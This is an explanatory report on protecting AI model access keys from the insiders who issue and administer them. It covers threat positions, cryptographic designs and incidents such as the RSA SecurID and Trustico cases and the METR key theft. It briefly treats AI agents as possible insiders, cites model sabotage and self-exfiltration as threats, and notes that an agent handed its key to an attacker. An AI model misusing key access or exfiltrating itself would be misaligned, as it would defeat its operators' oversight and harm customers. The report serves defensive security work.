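# Keeping AI model access keys secret from the people who issue and administer them

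## What AI model access keys are and which insiders can reach them

An AI model access key is secret data that lets a person or program use an AI model, or abilities of the model that are closed to others. Companies that run large models on their own machines give these keys to customers, whose programs send them with each request. Most computer security effort goes into keeping keys from outside thieves. Keeping a key from the organisation that granted it is a different problem, because that organisation has usually generated the key, kept some record of it, and set up the computers that check it.

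A credential is anything that proves a right of access, and its issuer is the party that grants it. The holder is the person, organisation or program that receives it. For AI models, the issuer is usually the developer or a cloud provider, and it nearly always checks the credential too, through its serving software (the programs that take in requests, run the model and send back answers). An insider is anyone with legitimate access to the systems that issue, store, check or use the key, including AI agents working with staff permissions.

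### A hospital applies for a restricted tier

Suppose a research group at a hospital works on treatments for dangerous respiratory viruses, and the public version of a leading model refuses many of its questions. The group applies to the developer for access to a restricted biology tier. The developer checks who the researchers are and what they work on, approves them, and issues a credential that lets them get answers to those questions.

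The hospital is invented, but tiers like this exist. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, and the company by default keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. The developer can therefore see the hospital's questions even if the key is hidden from its issuer. OpenAI has a similar scheme. Its application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission.

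The clearest figures on how much approval changes come from cybersecurity, where Anthropic has three tiers of access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the benefit as advanced capabilities with "reduced blocking classifiers", meaning fewer of the automatic filters that stop a request. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of one model, Claude Opus 5.5, with five attempts at each of ten multistage attack exercises. Without approval, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the lowest tier, they blocked 46 at some point and four succeeded. At the middle tier, for teams that carry out authorised attacks, they blocked none and the model completed 34.

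The gap is much smaller where the safeguards are rarely triggered. On a general benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic lists 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. A restricted tier therefore makes a large difference, but only for a narrow range of questions. According to the public descriptions, an account setting in the developer's service is what separates an approved customer from any other.

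### API keys, capability keys and weight keys

An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to a hosted model. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which programs exchange data with a service.) The key is normally a bearer credential, which means it works for whoever presents it, with no further proof of identity. If the hospital's account has access to the biology tier, so does anyone with a copy of its API key.

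A capability key is a secret that switches on restricted abilities inside a model. The restriction is built into the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training produces, instead of into filters around the model. Researchers have built models with such keys, though the commercial tiers described above appear to use account settings and filters.

Someone who steals a model's parameters (also called weights) can run the model on other machines without the developer's filters, so a developer may keep the weights encrypted on disk. The encryption key that protects them is the weight key. It is usually held by the serving software, which has to decrypt the weights into memory before it can answer anything. If patient confidentiality led the hospital to run an encrypted copy of the model on its own computers, the developer would want the weight key to reach the hospital's serving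 software but no person in either organisation.

### The cryptography in brief

Five operations recur in everything that follows.

A random key is a number that nobody can predict. The notation k ← {0,1}²⁵⁶ means that a computer picks 256 bits, each as if by tossing a coin. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, so guessing is hopeless. But whoever controls the computer can see the key it generates, and at most AI companies that computer belongs to the issuer.

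A hash function H turns any input k into a short string of fixed length, h = H(k), and nobody has a practical way to reverse a good one. A server can store h, discard k, and still recognise k later by hashing each key it receives and comparing the result with h. A person who reads h in the database cannot log in with it. This protects long random keys, but an attacker can find a short password by hashing likely guesses until one matches.

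Symmetric encryption uses the same key k to encrypt a message, c = Enc(k, m), and to decrypt it, m = Dec(k, c), so anyone who can encrypt can also decrypt. It is fast on large files, which makes it the natural choice for model weights.

Public-key encryption uses a public key pk, which anyone may have, and a private key sk, which stays with its owner. A message m is encrypted as c = Enc(pk, m) and decrypted as m = Dec(sk, c). The developer could encrypt a new API key with the hospital's public key before sending it, and nobody who copied the message on its way could read it. The developer would still know the API key, because encryption in transit doesn't hide a message from its sender.

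A digital signature uses a pair of keys the other way round. The owner signs a message m with the secret key, computing s = Sign(sk, m), and anyone can check the signature with the public key by running Verify(pk, m, s), which returns yes or no. The hospital can therefore prove who it is without revealing a secret. The server sends a fresh random number, the hospital's device signs it, and the server checks the signature against the public key on file. Cryptographers call this proof of possession. Passkeys, the replacement for passwords that many websites now offer, work this way. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of its restricted cybersecurity programme to use hardware-backed passkeys. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the private credential stays on a physical device.

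The issuer can also sign statements, such as "this public key belongs to the hospital, biology tier, valid until June". The serving software would then accept any statement whose signature verifies. An issuer's master key is the secret it uses to sign or compute credentials.

### Why insiders are a threat here

Developers use their strongest models in-house before anyone else gets them. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). Staff may also work with "helpful-only" models, which lack the safety filters that public models have. There are good reasons to make these models. Anthropic used one in a virology trial, for instance, to measure how much help the model could give. But an employee who can reach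 one has access to capabilities that customers, such as a hospital, don't get.

An employee who already has access to unfiltered models would usually have no reason to want the hospital's key. The greater worry is the many other insiders, such as support engineers, contractors and a cloud provider's administrators, who can reach the credential systems but have no access to unfiltered models. For the employee who does have that access, the key's only attraction is cover, because alarming questions about viruses look normal when they come from a group approved to ask them, and the log shows the hospital's name.

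If the issuer's staff could have used a customer's key, nobody can tell from the log alone who used it, and an honest issuer has no way to clear its own staff. This is a problem for a customer such as a hospital as much as for the developer. OpenAI's biology terms require the customer to report suspected misuse within 24 hours and to have its own insider-risk controls, such as periodic access reviews and separation of duties. The customer must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties from "any use of the Approved Access Credentials" in violation of the terms, unless it is a government body that the law bars from agreeing to this.

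AI companies themselves say their defences against determined insiders are weak. Delaney and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as an employee working with a foreign intelligence service, from the scope of ASL-3, one of its graded protection standards. Anthropic wrote that stopping them would take more security investment than it had yet made.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) rank nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, with some overlap because states can recruit employees. They single out executives for scrutiny because senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the review afterwards. Their ranking is for secret tampering with models, so it only partly applies to keys. They leave out financially motivated criminals because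 tampering isn't very profitable, but a working key to a restricted model can be sold, so these criminals are probably a threat to keys as well.

An AI model can also be an insider. Delaney and colleagues point out that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes sabotage and self-exfiltration by models among the insider threats its signatories should protect against. An AI agent that can merge code into the serving software without human review has the same power over keys as an engineer who can do so.

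### Six insider positions

The positions below are listed roughly from least to most powerful. One person may hold several of them or, in a small company, all of them.

1. A reader of the credential database can see stored records and change nothing. If the issuer stores API keys as they are, this person learns every one of them. If it stores only hashes, they learn nothing that the server would accept.
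2. An operator of the issuing service can create keys, reset them, and move accounts between tiers. Where the service generates the keys, a dishonest operator may be able to copy one at the moment of creation. These actions normally leave entries in a log.
3. A holder of the master key can produce valid credentials on a laptop, away from the issuing service and its log. The serving software has no means of telling them from genuine ones, since mathematically they are genuine.
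4. Someone who can change the serving software can record every key that arrives, or make the software accept requests that carry no key at all.
5. Someone who can change the holder's client software, the program or code library that the hospital runs to reach the model, can act on the hospital's side of the wire. The developer often writes this software. An altered version could copy a secret that the hospital generated itself and never sent to anyone.
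6. Someone with physical access to the machines can attach probes, read memory chips or swap components, and so attack the hardware on which every software protection rests.

The order of the upper half is debatable. A change to the client software affects only the key holders who install it, while a change to the serving software affects everyone at once. The client software ranks higher here because changing it defeats measures that would stop insiders in every earlier position, including never letting keys leave the hospital. Physical access comes last for a similar reason, although it takes more skill and time than editing a line of code and works only on machines within reach.

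### Learning, duplicating and bypassing

An insider can misuse an access key system in three ways: by learning the holder's secret, by issuing a second valid credential without knowing that secret, or by bypassing the check and reaching the model with no valid credential. Hiding the key from its issuer addresses only the first, though people often assume it covers all three.

Even if the hospital keeps its private key on a hardware device, so that nobody at the developer can learn it, an operator of the issuing service can open the hospital's account and register a second public key whose private half the operator holds. The server then accepts both keys. Account recovery does much the same thing, since it gives a new credential to someone who cannot present the old one. *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that once a user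 enrols in OpenAI's stricter login setting, OpenAI's support staff can no longer help with recovery. This removes one way to add a credential, but it does not by itself restrain an administrator who can edit the list of registered keys or an engineer who can switch off the key check.

Now suppose the developer prevents duplicate credentials by requiring that several people approve each new one and that it be entered in a public record before it takes effect. The hospital uses an ordinary API key, which reaches the server in readable form with every request. An engineer who turns on detailed logging can copy that key and use it from home, without creating a second credential that someone could find. The same engineer could also get in without the key by adding an exception to the server's credential check.

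Last, suppose that nobody can bypass the check, because the machines run only serving software that outside reviewers have approved, and that software never skips it. Even when the software works as the reviewers intended, someone who can read the database and finds the hospital's API key there in plain text can use it to get in. Someone who holds the master key can also get in by signing a new credential in the hospital's name.

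The same three acts take different forms for the other kinds of key:

| | Learn the secret | Issue a duplicate | Bypass the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Copy it from a database, log or request | Add a second key to the hospital's account | Make the serving software skip the check |
| Capability key | Copy it from the training data or from a prompt | Train the model to respond to a second secret | Run a version of the model that has no lock |
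| Weight key | Copy it from the system that stores it | Register another machine as entitled to use it | Copy the decrypted weights from a running server's memory |

They also differ in how far the developer can undo them. The developer can cancel a stolen API key in seconds, and can delete a duplicate or repair the serving software once somebody notices. But it cannot recall a copy of the decrypted weights, and whoever has one can train out the remaining safeguards.

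## How an ordinary API key is created, stored and exposed

To create an API key, someone at the hospital presses a button in the developer's web console. The issuing service, which runs on the developer's server, then picks 256 random bits, k ← {0,1}²⁵⁶, and writes them as a string of about 43 characters, usually with a fixed prefix so that automatic scanners can recognise the key if it appears in public code. At this point the plain key exists only in the memory of that one program. Engineers who can change the program could copy the key, and so could administrators who can read the machine's memory. An engineer could also learn every key without copying any, by replacing the random number generator with one whose output they can predict.

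The service sends k to the hospital's browser over an encrypted connection, and the browser typically displays it once. The encryption often ends at a separate machine on the edge of the developer's network, so the people who run that machine could also read k. Anyone who can edit the web page's code could read it too.

A careful provider then computes h = H(k), stores h in its database next to the account name and access tier, and discards k. People who can read the database see h but not k. The "shown only once" rule is consistent with hashing but doesn't prove it, because a provider could keep k and never display it again. Customers sometimes take the rule as a sign that the provider has kept no copy.

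From then on, the hospital's programs send k itself with every request. The serving software decrypts the request, computes H(k), looks up the matching record, checks that nobody has cancelled the key, and passes the request on with the account's name and tier attached. A well-built service removes k before the request reaches the program that runs the model, which doesn't need it. But the plain key still passes through the checking program's memory with each request, perhaps thousands of times a day, and an engineer who controls that program can copy it then.

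Logging can expose the key to many more people. The service should log only a short identifier for the key. But if an engineer turns on detailed logging to debug a problem, and the logs include request headers (the part of the message that carries the key), the key ends up in files that support staff and analysts can search. They can then read the key without changing any code, and backups may preserve those files for months.

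To cancel the key, an operator needs only h to find its record and mark it as revoked. Revocation usually takes effect quickly, but large services keep temporary copies of their records on many machines, and these copies take time to update. The security firm Aikido reported that deleted Google API keys kept working for up to 23 minutes, according to The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads*. An insider who can write to the database could also remove the mark later, and the old key would work again for anyone who had kept it.

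### What hashing prevents

A database administrator who copies h would have to guess k to recover it from h, which takes 2²⁵⁵ guesses on average, or about 6 × 10⁷⁶. At 10²¹ guesses a second, the search would take roughly 10⁴⁸ years.

Passwords are much easier to guess. A good graphics card can hash ten billion likely passwords in about a second. Websites therefore hash passwords with deliberately slow functions. They also add a salt, a random value that differs for each user, so that an attacker has to repeat the work for every account.

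A 256-bit random key needs neither a salt nor a slow hash. An attacker has no list of likely keys to try, and two customers will never draw the same one. A slow hash would delay every request, because the server has to compute it each time, and a separate salt for each key would stop the server from finding the record by looking up h. This depends on the key being properly random. If a faulty generator can produce only 2⁴⁰ different keys, the same graphics card can try them all in about two minutes.

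So a plain hash is enough against someone who can only read the database, but someone who can also write to it can, without knowing k, make up a key k′, compute h′ = H(k′), and add h′ to the hospital's account. The hospital's own key still works, so the hospital notices nothing. A provider can block this with a keyed hash, which takes a secret as a second input, provided the database staff don't have that secret. The keyed hash has to cover the account name and tier as well as the key. Otherwise a dishonest administrator could open an ordinary account, get a genuine key for it, and move that key's hash into the hospital's record.

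Neither kind of hash stops an engineer who edits the code. The engineer can add one line to the issuing service that saves k just before the service hashes it, or one line to the checking service that saves k whenever it arrives. One line in the checking service can also make it accept a string the engineer chose, without checking the database.

### Services that need the key itself

Some services cannot hash their customers' keys, because they have to pass them on. A model gateway, for example, forwards requests from a customer's programs to one or more AI providers, adding the customer's API key for each provider. OpenAI's servers would reject H(k), so the gateway has to keep k. It can encrypt its stored keys, but its software then has to decrypt one for each request. Unless special hardware limits decryption to approved software, anyone who controls the gateway's software can decrypt the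 keys too.

OpenCode Console is a gateway of this kind, run by the makers of a popular AI coding tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* explains that teams use it to share access to models without showing the underlying keys to individual members. This protects the keys from some insiders, the customer's own staff, but it also means that one company holds usable keys for many customers.

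On 16 October 2026 outsiders got into an old system that OpenCode was about to shut down, and may have taken keys belonging to 1.4% of Console's users. OpenCode had not disclosed how they got in when Global Security Mag (2026) covered the attack four days later. Some users found charges of hundreds of dollars on their AI accounts and several reported more than $1,000, according to UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users*. Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they thought compromised, and OpenAI returned its customers' lost credits. OpenCode called the incident a distillation attack, in which thieves collect models' answers to train another model, but some experts doubted this. Deleting a key from Console does not disable it at OpenAI or Anthropic (Clubic, *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées et des utilisateurs facturés*), so users also had to cancel their keys with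 each provider.

Companies that host other people's software are in a similar position, because programmers commonly put API keys in environment variables, settings that a program reads when it starts. In August 2026 attackers obtained customers' environment variables from Zeabur, a Taiwanese hosting platform, including keys for OpenAI and Anthropic, and ran up charges with them, according to the OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026). After a breach in April 2026 at Vercel, a larger host, the security company Trend Micro found that Vercel had encrypted stored credentials only if they counted as "sensitive", so an attacker with internal access could read the others. An employee with the same access presumably could have read them too.

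A gateway can at least keep keys for less time. ProofStudio, a website for writing computer-checked proofs, lets users bring their own API key for its AI assistant. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) cites the OpenCode breach as a warning and describes a more cautious design. The server holds keys only in memory and drops them when the session ends, by default after 100 minutes, so an intruder who copied the site's disks would find no keys. Nagashima acknowledges that users still have to trust the service while their keys are in use.

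### RSA SecurID

The costliest known theft from an issuer's store of customer secrets is probably still that of RSA, a security company, in 2011. RSA sold SecurID fobs, small devices that display a six-digit code, which the user types in along with a password. Each fob contains a random 128-bit number called its seed, which RSA set at the factory. According to Boston University's *The March 2011 RSA Hack*, a set of lecture slides, the fob computes its code as

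code = H(seed, time, serial number)

and shows a new one every 30 or 60 seconds. The server that checks the code has to do the same calculation, so it needs the seed itself and can't make do with a hash of it.

RSA kept its copies of the seeds on one well-protected server that it called the "seed warehouse", according to WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*. Anyone who took the seeds could potentially clone customers' fobs. In March 2011 RSA announced that hackers had stolen SecurID secrets. The hackers were outsiders, and *The RSA Hack, Ten Years On* (Ladkin, 2021) identifies them as a Chinese state actor.

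At least three large defence contractors, including Lockheed Martin, then reported attempts to break in using the stolen data. In June RSA said it would replace all of its roughly 40 million fobs. A post on the security blog Good Enough Security, *rsa securid debacle why it happened* (2011), puts the direct cost at $66 million or more.

Another blog, Darknet (2011), argued that RSA should never have known its customers' seeds or been able to regenerate them. This seems right, even if it would have been inconvenient. The customer's login server needed the seeds to work, while RSA's copy mainly created a risk for the customer. An RSA administrator with access to the warehouse could have taken the seeds more easily than the hackers did.

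### Careless holders and outside thieves

Most known leaks of AI keys start with the people who use the keys. In early 2025, a technical employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, carelessly published a key on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitGuardian, a firm that scans for such leaks, alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). The key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, some apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla.

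Another xAI key leaked on 13 July 2025, when an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency carelessly published a script containing it on GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key gave access to at least 52 models, one of them created four days earlier. The script soon disappeared from GitHub, but the key still worked, because removing a published copy does not change the record on the issuer's server.

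Leaks like these are common. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets of all kinds on public GitHub pages in 2025, with leaks of AI-service secrets up 81%. Cox reports in *People Are Pirating GPT-4 By Scraping Exposed API Keys* that in 2023 one person claimed to have found over 1,000 working OpenAI keys on Replit, a collaborative coding site, and offered free use of a stolen account with a $150,000 limit.

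METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, described the best-documented theft, in which an outsider took one of its own keys in March 2026. A researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page that AI had largely written. A flaw in that software silently turned off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker found the server and got the API key by asking one of the agents for it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

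METR was slow to notice because its staff were used to heavy usage and spurious error messages, its dashboard didn't show rejected requests to everyone, and nobody had to pay a bill. The damage could have been worse, but the stolen key gave access only to public models. METR keeps its keys to unreleased models, and to models without their usual safeguards, behind separate barriers. In May 2026 a different group of attackers probed METR's systems, possibly seeking access to frontier models.

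By late 2026 criminals were regularly reselling stolen access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November, describes break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated that year. In all of them outsiders ran AI models at a victim's expense. The charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some cases and reached $1 million at some organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

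Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes one reseller, Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250, and Google concluded that Jet Night could profit only by using stolen keys. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly a million dollars.

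One group of these intruders also tried to generate additional API keys inside victims' accounts, according to Google's report as quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. Cancelling the stolen key would not have disabled any new keys. Another attacker exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program, to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials.

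### The thin record on malicious staff

None of these cases involved an AI provider's employee deliberately taking a customer's key, and no well-documented case of that kind appears to be public. The evidence about malicious insiders comes from elsewhere. Intel 471, a company that monitors criminal forums, counted 41 insider-related posts in 2025. In 19 of them the poster was looking for an insider, and in 14 the poster claimed to have one. In April 2026 the company saw an auction of administrator access to a company's login system that included an insider available at all hours to help the buyer.

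Intel 471 thinks negligent insiders probably create the most risk for cloud services, followed by insiders who have been tricked, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are recruiting the people who hold cloud logins*. The AI cases fit this ranking quite well if METR's talkative agent counts as a tricked insider. Meta is the only large AI developer the article mentions, and the criminals there wanted help with banned accounts and user data.

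The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such thefts don't happen. Intel 471 says that recruitment moves to private channels, so its figures likely understate the volume. METR took weeks to notice $600,000 of usage, and a provider's staff member who sent a few dozen questions under a hospital's name would be far harder to spot. If the hospital did notice, it would probably suspect a leak on its own side first, because most leaks begin with the customer.

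### Short-lived signed tokens

Stolen keys do so much damage partly because they stay valid for months. The US standards agency NIST has warned that static API keys and long-lived bearer tokens don't prove who is presenting them. It advises issuing credentials for AI agents on demand, for a particular recipient and only for as long as needed, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

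A signed token can meet much of this advice. The issuing service writes a short statement T, such as "hospital, biology tier, this model, expires at 14:10", and signs it to produce s = Sign(sk, T). The hospital's program sends T and s with its request. The serving software runs Verify(pk, T, s) and answers if the signature is valid and the token hasn't expired. It needs no database of customers' secrets, hashed or otherwise. A thief can use a stolen token only until 14:10, and only for the model it names.

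*Dynaseal* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to apps that run on phones and other devices. An app company could build its API key into the app, where users can extract it, or pass every request through its own server, which is slow and uses a lot of bandwidth. With Dynaseal, the company's server signs a short-lived token that fixes the model and a usage limit, and the device sends the token directly to the model service. In the paper's experiments, this method cut traffic through the company's server by up to 99% compared with relaying and added no delay for the device.

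An insider now wants the signing key sk, which is a master key. A dishonest employee has to copy ordinary API keys one customer at a time, but with sk they can write a token for any customer, at any tier, with any expiry date. Some token systems are weaker still because they make and check tokens with the same symmetric key, so every server that can check a token can also forge one. Tokens are also harder to cancel early, since a server that never consults a database will accept a token until it expires.

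The hospital's program must also prove that it is entitled to a new token when the current one expires. If it uses an ordinary API key for this, the provider still receives a long-lived secret in readable form, though less often. Ganesan's design, which has not yet been fully built, instead uses a private key that never leaves secure hardware on the customer's side.

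## Keys that the holder generates and the issuer never sees

The simplest way to keep a long-lived secret out of the issuer's systems is never to send it there. The hospital generates a key pair on its own machine, keeps the private key sk, and gives the developer only the public key pk. Nobody at the developer can then copy sk from a database, a log or a server's memory, because it was never there.

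Registration takes four steps.

1. The hospital's device picks sk at random and computes pk from it. Ideally this happens inside a security chip that can sign with sk but has no command for exporting it.
2. The developer's server sends a fresh random number, called a challenge.
3. The device signs the challenge together with pk and the account name, and returns the signature along with pk.
4. If the signature verifies, the server either stores pk in the hospital's account record or signs a certificate, a statement that pk belongs to the hospital.

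The signature in step 3 is a proof of possession of the private key. Without it, a rival laboratory could register the hospital's public key under its own name, and the developer might then attribute the hospital's signed requests to the rival. The proof doesn't show that the device belongs to the hospital, so someone the developer already recognises, such as an account administrator, has to be logged in during registration.

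When the hospital calls the model, its program signs either a new challenge from the server or the request itself. Signing a challenge requires an extra round trip but shows that the signature is fresh. Signing the request avoids that trip and lets the server detect changes made to the contents in transit. The program then has to include the time and a unique number in the signed request, and the server has to store recent numbers and reject repeats, or anyone who copied the request could send it again.

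### Schnorr signatures

Schnorr's signature scheme shows why the public key is no use to an impostor. It uses a group, a set of elements that a computer can multiply together, and a starting element g. The powers g, g², g³ and so on run through q different elements before they repeat, where q is a prime of about 256 bits. Computing g^x from x is fast. Recovering x from g^x is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a practical way to solve it on an ordinary computer.

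The hospital's private key is a random number x between 1 and q − 1, and its public key is X = g^x. To sign a message m, its device picks a new random number r and computes

R = g^r

e = H(R, X, m)

s = r + e·x (mod q)

The signature is the pair (R, s). The server recomputes e from R, X and m, and accepts if

g^s = R · X^e

An honest signature always passes, because g^s = g^(r + e·x) = g^r · (g^x)^e = R · X^e.

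A toy example uses the powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat every q = 11 steps. If x = 7, then X = 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13 after division by 23. Let r = 4, so R = 2⁴ = 16, and suppose the hash gives e = 3. Then s = 4 + 3·7 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11. The server computes 2³ = 8 and 16 · 13³, which also leaves 8 after division by 23.

Suppose a member of the developer's staff has X and wants to sign a new message. If they choose R first, the hash determines e, and finding the right s is a discrete logarithm problem. If they choose s and e first, they can easily compute an R that satisfies the equation, but the hash of that R must equal the e they chose, and the chance of that is about one in 2²⁵⁶. The best known attack for recovering x takes around 2¹²⁸ steps in a well-chosen group, or about 11 billion years at 10²¹ steps a second. A large quantum computer could recover x much faster, so the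 industry is moving to newer schemes such as ML-DSA, which separate the public and private keys in the same way.

Old signatures don't help either, as long as r is fresh each time, because each one gives a single equation with two unknowns, r and x. If the device ever uses the same r for two messages, anyone holding both signatures can subtract one from the other and get

x = (s₁ − s₂) / (e₁ − e₂) (mod q)

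If the hospital's random number generator is bad, it could expose the private key to anyone who reads the developer's logs. Many modern schemes avoid this by computing r, the secret number used to make each signature, from the private key and the message.

Signatures also help an honest developer clear its own staff of misusing the hospital's access. If the hospital signs whole requests and the developer keeps the signatures, an outside investigator can check each one against X. A valid signature shows that someone used the hospital's private key, but not who at the hospital used it or whether a thief had the device.

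### Certificate requests and the Trustico case

Websites have used holder-generated keys for decades. A site proves its identity to browsers with a certificate signed by a certificate authority, a company that browser makers trust to check who controls a domain. To get a certificate, the site's owner generates a key pair and sends the authority a certificate signing request. Under RFC 2986, which defines the format of these requests, the owner uses the private key to sign a block containing the owner's name, the public key and some optional attributes. The signature is the proof of possession, but it needn't be recent because it doesn't include a challenge from the authority.

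Many customers found this too complicated, and some sellers offered to generate the keys for them. Böck's *Trustico debacle shows risk of key generation by resellers* (2018) reports that one such reseller, Trustico, advertised certificates that required no signing request. A customer could press a button on Trustico's web page and receive a private key and a certificate. Trustico kept copies of many of the private keys.

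This came out because of a commercial dispute. Trustico had sold certificates from Symantec, whose certificate business had passed to the authority DigiCert, and was switching to a competitor. On 2 February 2018 it asked DigiCert to cancel its customers' certificates, about 50,000 in all. Rowley (2018), in *How do you handle mass revocation requests?*, gives DigiCert's account. DigiCert refused to cancel certificates on a reseller's word and asked for proof that the keys were compromised. On 27 February Trustico emailed it a file of 23,000 private keys, each matched to a customer. DigiCert checked that the keys were genuine and, under an industry rule that allows 24 hours, set about cancelling those certificates the next day. (DigiCert (2018) put the number at approximately 20,000 in its public statement.)

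Trustico denied that any private key had been compromised, and said it had acted because it distrusted Symantec's systems. Others in the discussion Rowley started pointed out that emailing the keys had compromised them, even if they had been safe before. One customer, who had bought thousands of certificates through Trustico, wrote that Trustico could produce only the keys its own web page had generated. If this is right, the keys of customers who had made their own and sent signing requests were not exposed.

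Anyone at Trustico with access to the stored keys could have impersonated a customer's website to visitors whose traffic they could redirect. Outsiders may have been able to get the keys too. After the story broke, according to Böck, someone found a flaw in Trustico's website that let a visitor run commands on the server with full administrator rights. No theft of the keys is known. DigiCert never had the keys until Trustico sent them, so the weak point was a middleman that the authority's audits and most customers had overlooked. A reseller of AI access that offered to "set up your keys for you" would be in the same position.

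Browser makers have since banned the practice for certificate authorities. Mozilla's *CA/Forbidden or Problematic Practices* forbids an authority to generate key pairs for website certificates, except for its own sites, but still allows it for email certificates. SwissSign, a Swiss authority, told its customers that they would have to create their own keys from then on, and gave them the command for doing so (*Changes to Key Generation Methods for SSL Certificates*). The ban came later to the industry's common rulebook, the Baseline Requirements, and browser representatives were still discussing how to add it in May 2020 (CA/Browser Forum, *Subscriber key pair generation by the CA*, 2020). It is now in the section on *Subscriber Key Pair Generation*, and the rulebook also requires customers to keep their private keys confidential (CA/Browser Forum, *Latest Baseline Requirements*).

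These rules bind authorities directly and resellers only indirectly. They also leave open whether an authority breaks them by supplying the software that the customer uses to generate the key, a question one participant raised in the CA/Browser Forum discussion. The same question arises when AI customers generate keys with a developer's client software.

### Passkeys and sender-bound tokens

Passkeys follow the WebAuthn standard, under which the user's device generates a separate key pair for each site. At each login, the browser includes the site's address in what the device signs, so a fake site can't obtain a signature that the real one would accept. The device also records whether the user touched or unlocked it.

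For the hospital's researchers, passkeys protect little beyond the login page. After a successful login, the server gives the browser a session cookie, which is a bearer credential, and an insider who can read the server's memory can copy it. A logged-in administrator can also create ordinary API keys. Passkeys don't suit unattended programs either, because they normally need a human gesture at each use.

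Programs usually get an access token instead, like the short-lived signed token in the previous section. Two standards tie such a token to a key pair that the client holds, so a copy of the token is useless without the private key.

RFC 8705 uses mutual TLS, in which the client proves that it holds a private key while setting up the encrypted connection, just as a web server normally does. The issuing service puts a hash of the client's certificate into the token, and the server that receives the token compares this hash with the certificate on the connection.

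RFC 9449, known as DPoP, works without client certificates. The token T contains a hash of the client's public key, and the client attaches a new signed proof to each request:

P = Sign(sk, method, address, time, unique number, H(T))

The server checks that the key that signed P matches the hash in T, that the address in P is the server's own, and that P is recent. Someone who finds T and P in an old log can't use them to make a new proof.

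DPoP is weaker against an insider who sees requests live, because its proof doesn't cover the request body, which for an AI model contains the question. An engineer on the request's path could keep the hospital's token and proof, replace the question, and send the altered request while the proof is still valid. This fails if the server remembers the proof's unique number and the original request arrives first. RFC 9421, a separate standard for signing web requests, lets the client sign a hash of the body as well.

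Neither standard stops someone who has the issuer's master key from signing a token that contains a hash of their own public key. Request signing also helps only if the holder alone has the signing key. Amazon Web Services has long had customers sign requests with a secret access key, but Amazon generates that key and checks signatures with a symmetric method, so its systems must be able to compute the same signature as the customer.

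### What AI providers accept

OpenAI comes closest to RFC 8705. Under OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*, a customer uploads the public certificate of its private certificate authority, and every later request in that organisation or project must include a client certificate that chains to it. The hospital can generate all the private keys itself, but each request still needs an API key or token as well as the certificate.

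This is still useful against the issuer's own staff. A support engineer who finds the hospital's API key in a log can't use it from home without also having one of the hospital's private keys. xAI sells something similar to enterprise customers (xAI's *mTLS Authentication*). Outside AI, the payments company Circle has its customers generate a key pair, send a signing request and present the resulting certificate alongside an API key (Circle's *How-to*).

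Workload identity federation goes further by removing the long-lived API key. A workload is any program that runs unattended. The hospital's identity provider, the system that already authenticates its staff and programs, signs a short statement such as "this is the virology group's analysis program". The program sends the signed statement to the AI company, which checks the signature with the identity provider's public key and compares the statement with rules the hospital has set. If both checks pass, the company returns a short-lived access token. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* and Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* both describe this exchange.

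Both companies also let a customer upload the identity provider's public keys, so the hospital could generate a signing key in its own hardware, upload the public half, and sign its own statements. But most customers will probably rely on Amazon, Google or Microsoft as the identity provider, and then an insider at that company could sign a statement in the hospital's name. Anthropic's *Authentication* warns that federation is only as strong as the identity provider's configuration, and that a static cloud password one step earlier in the chain can undermine it.

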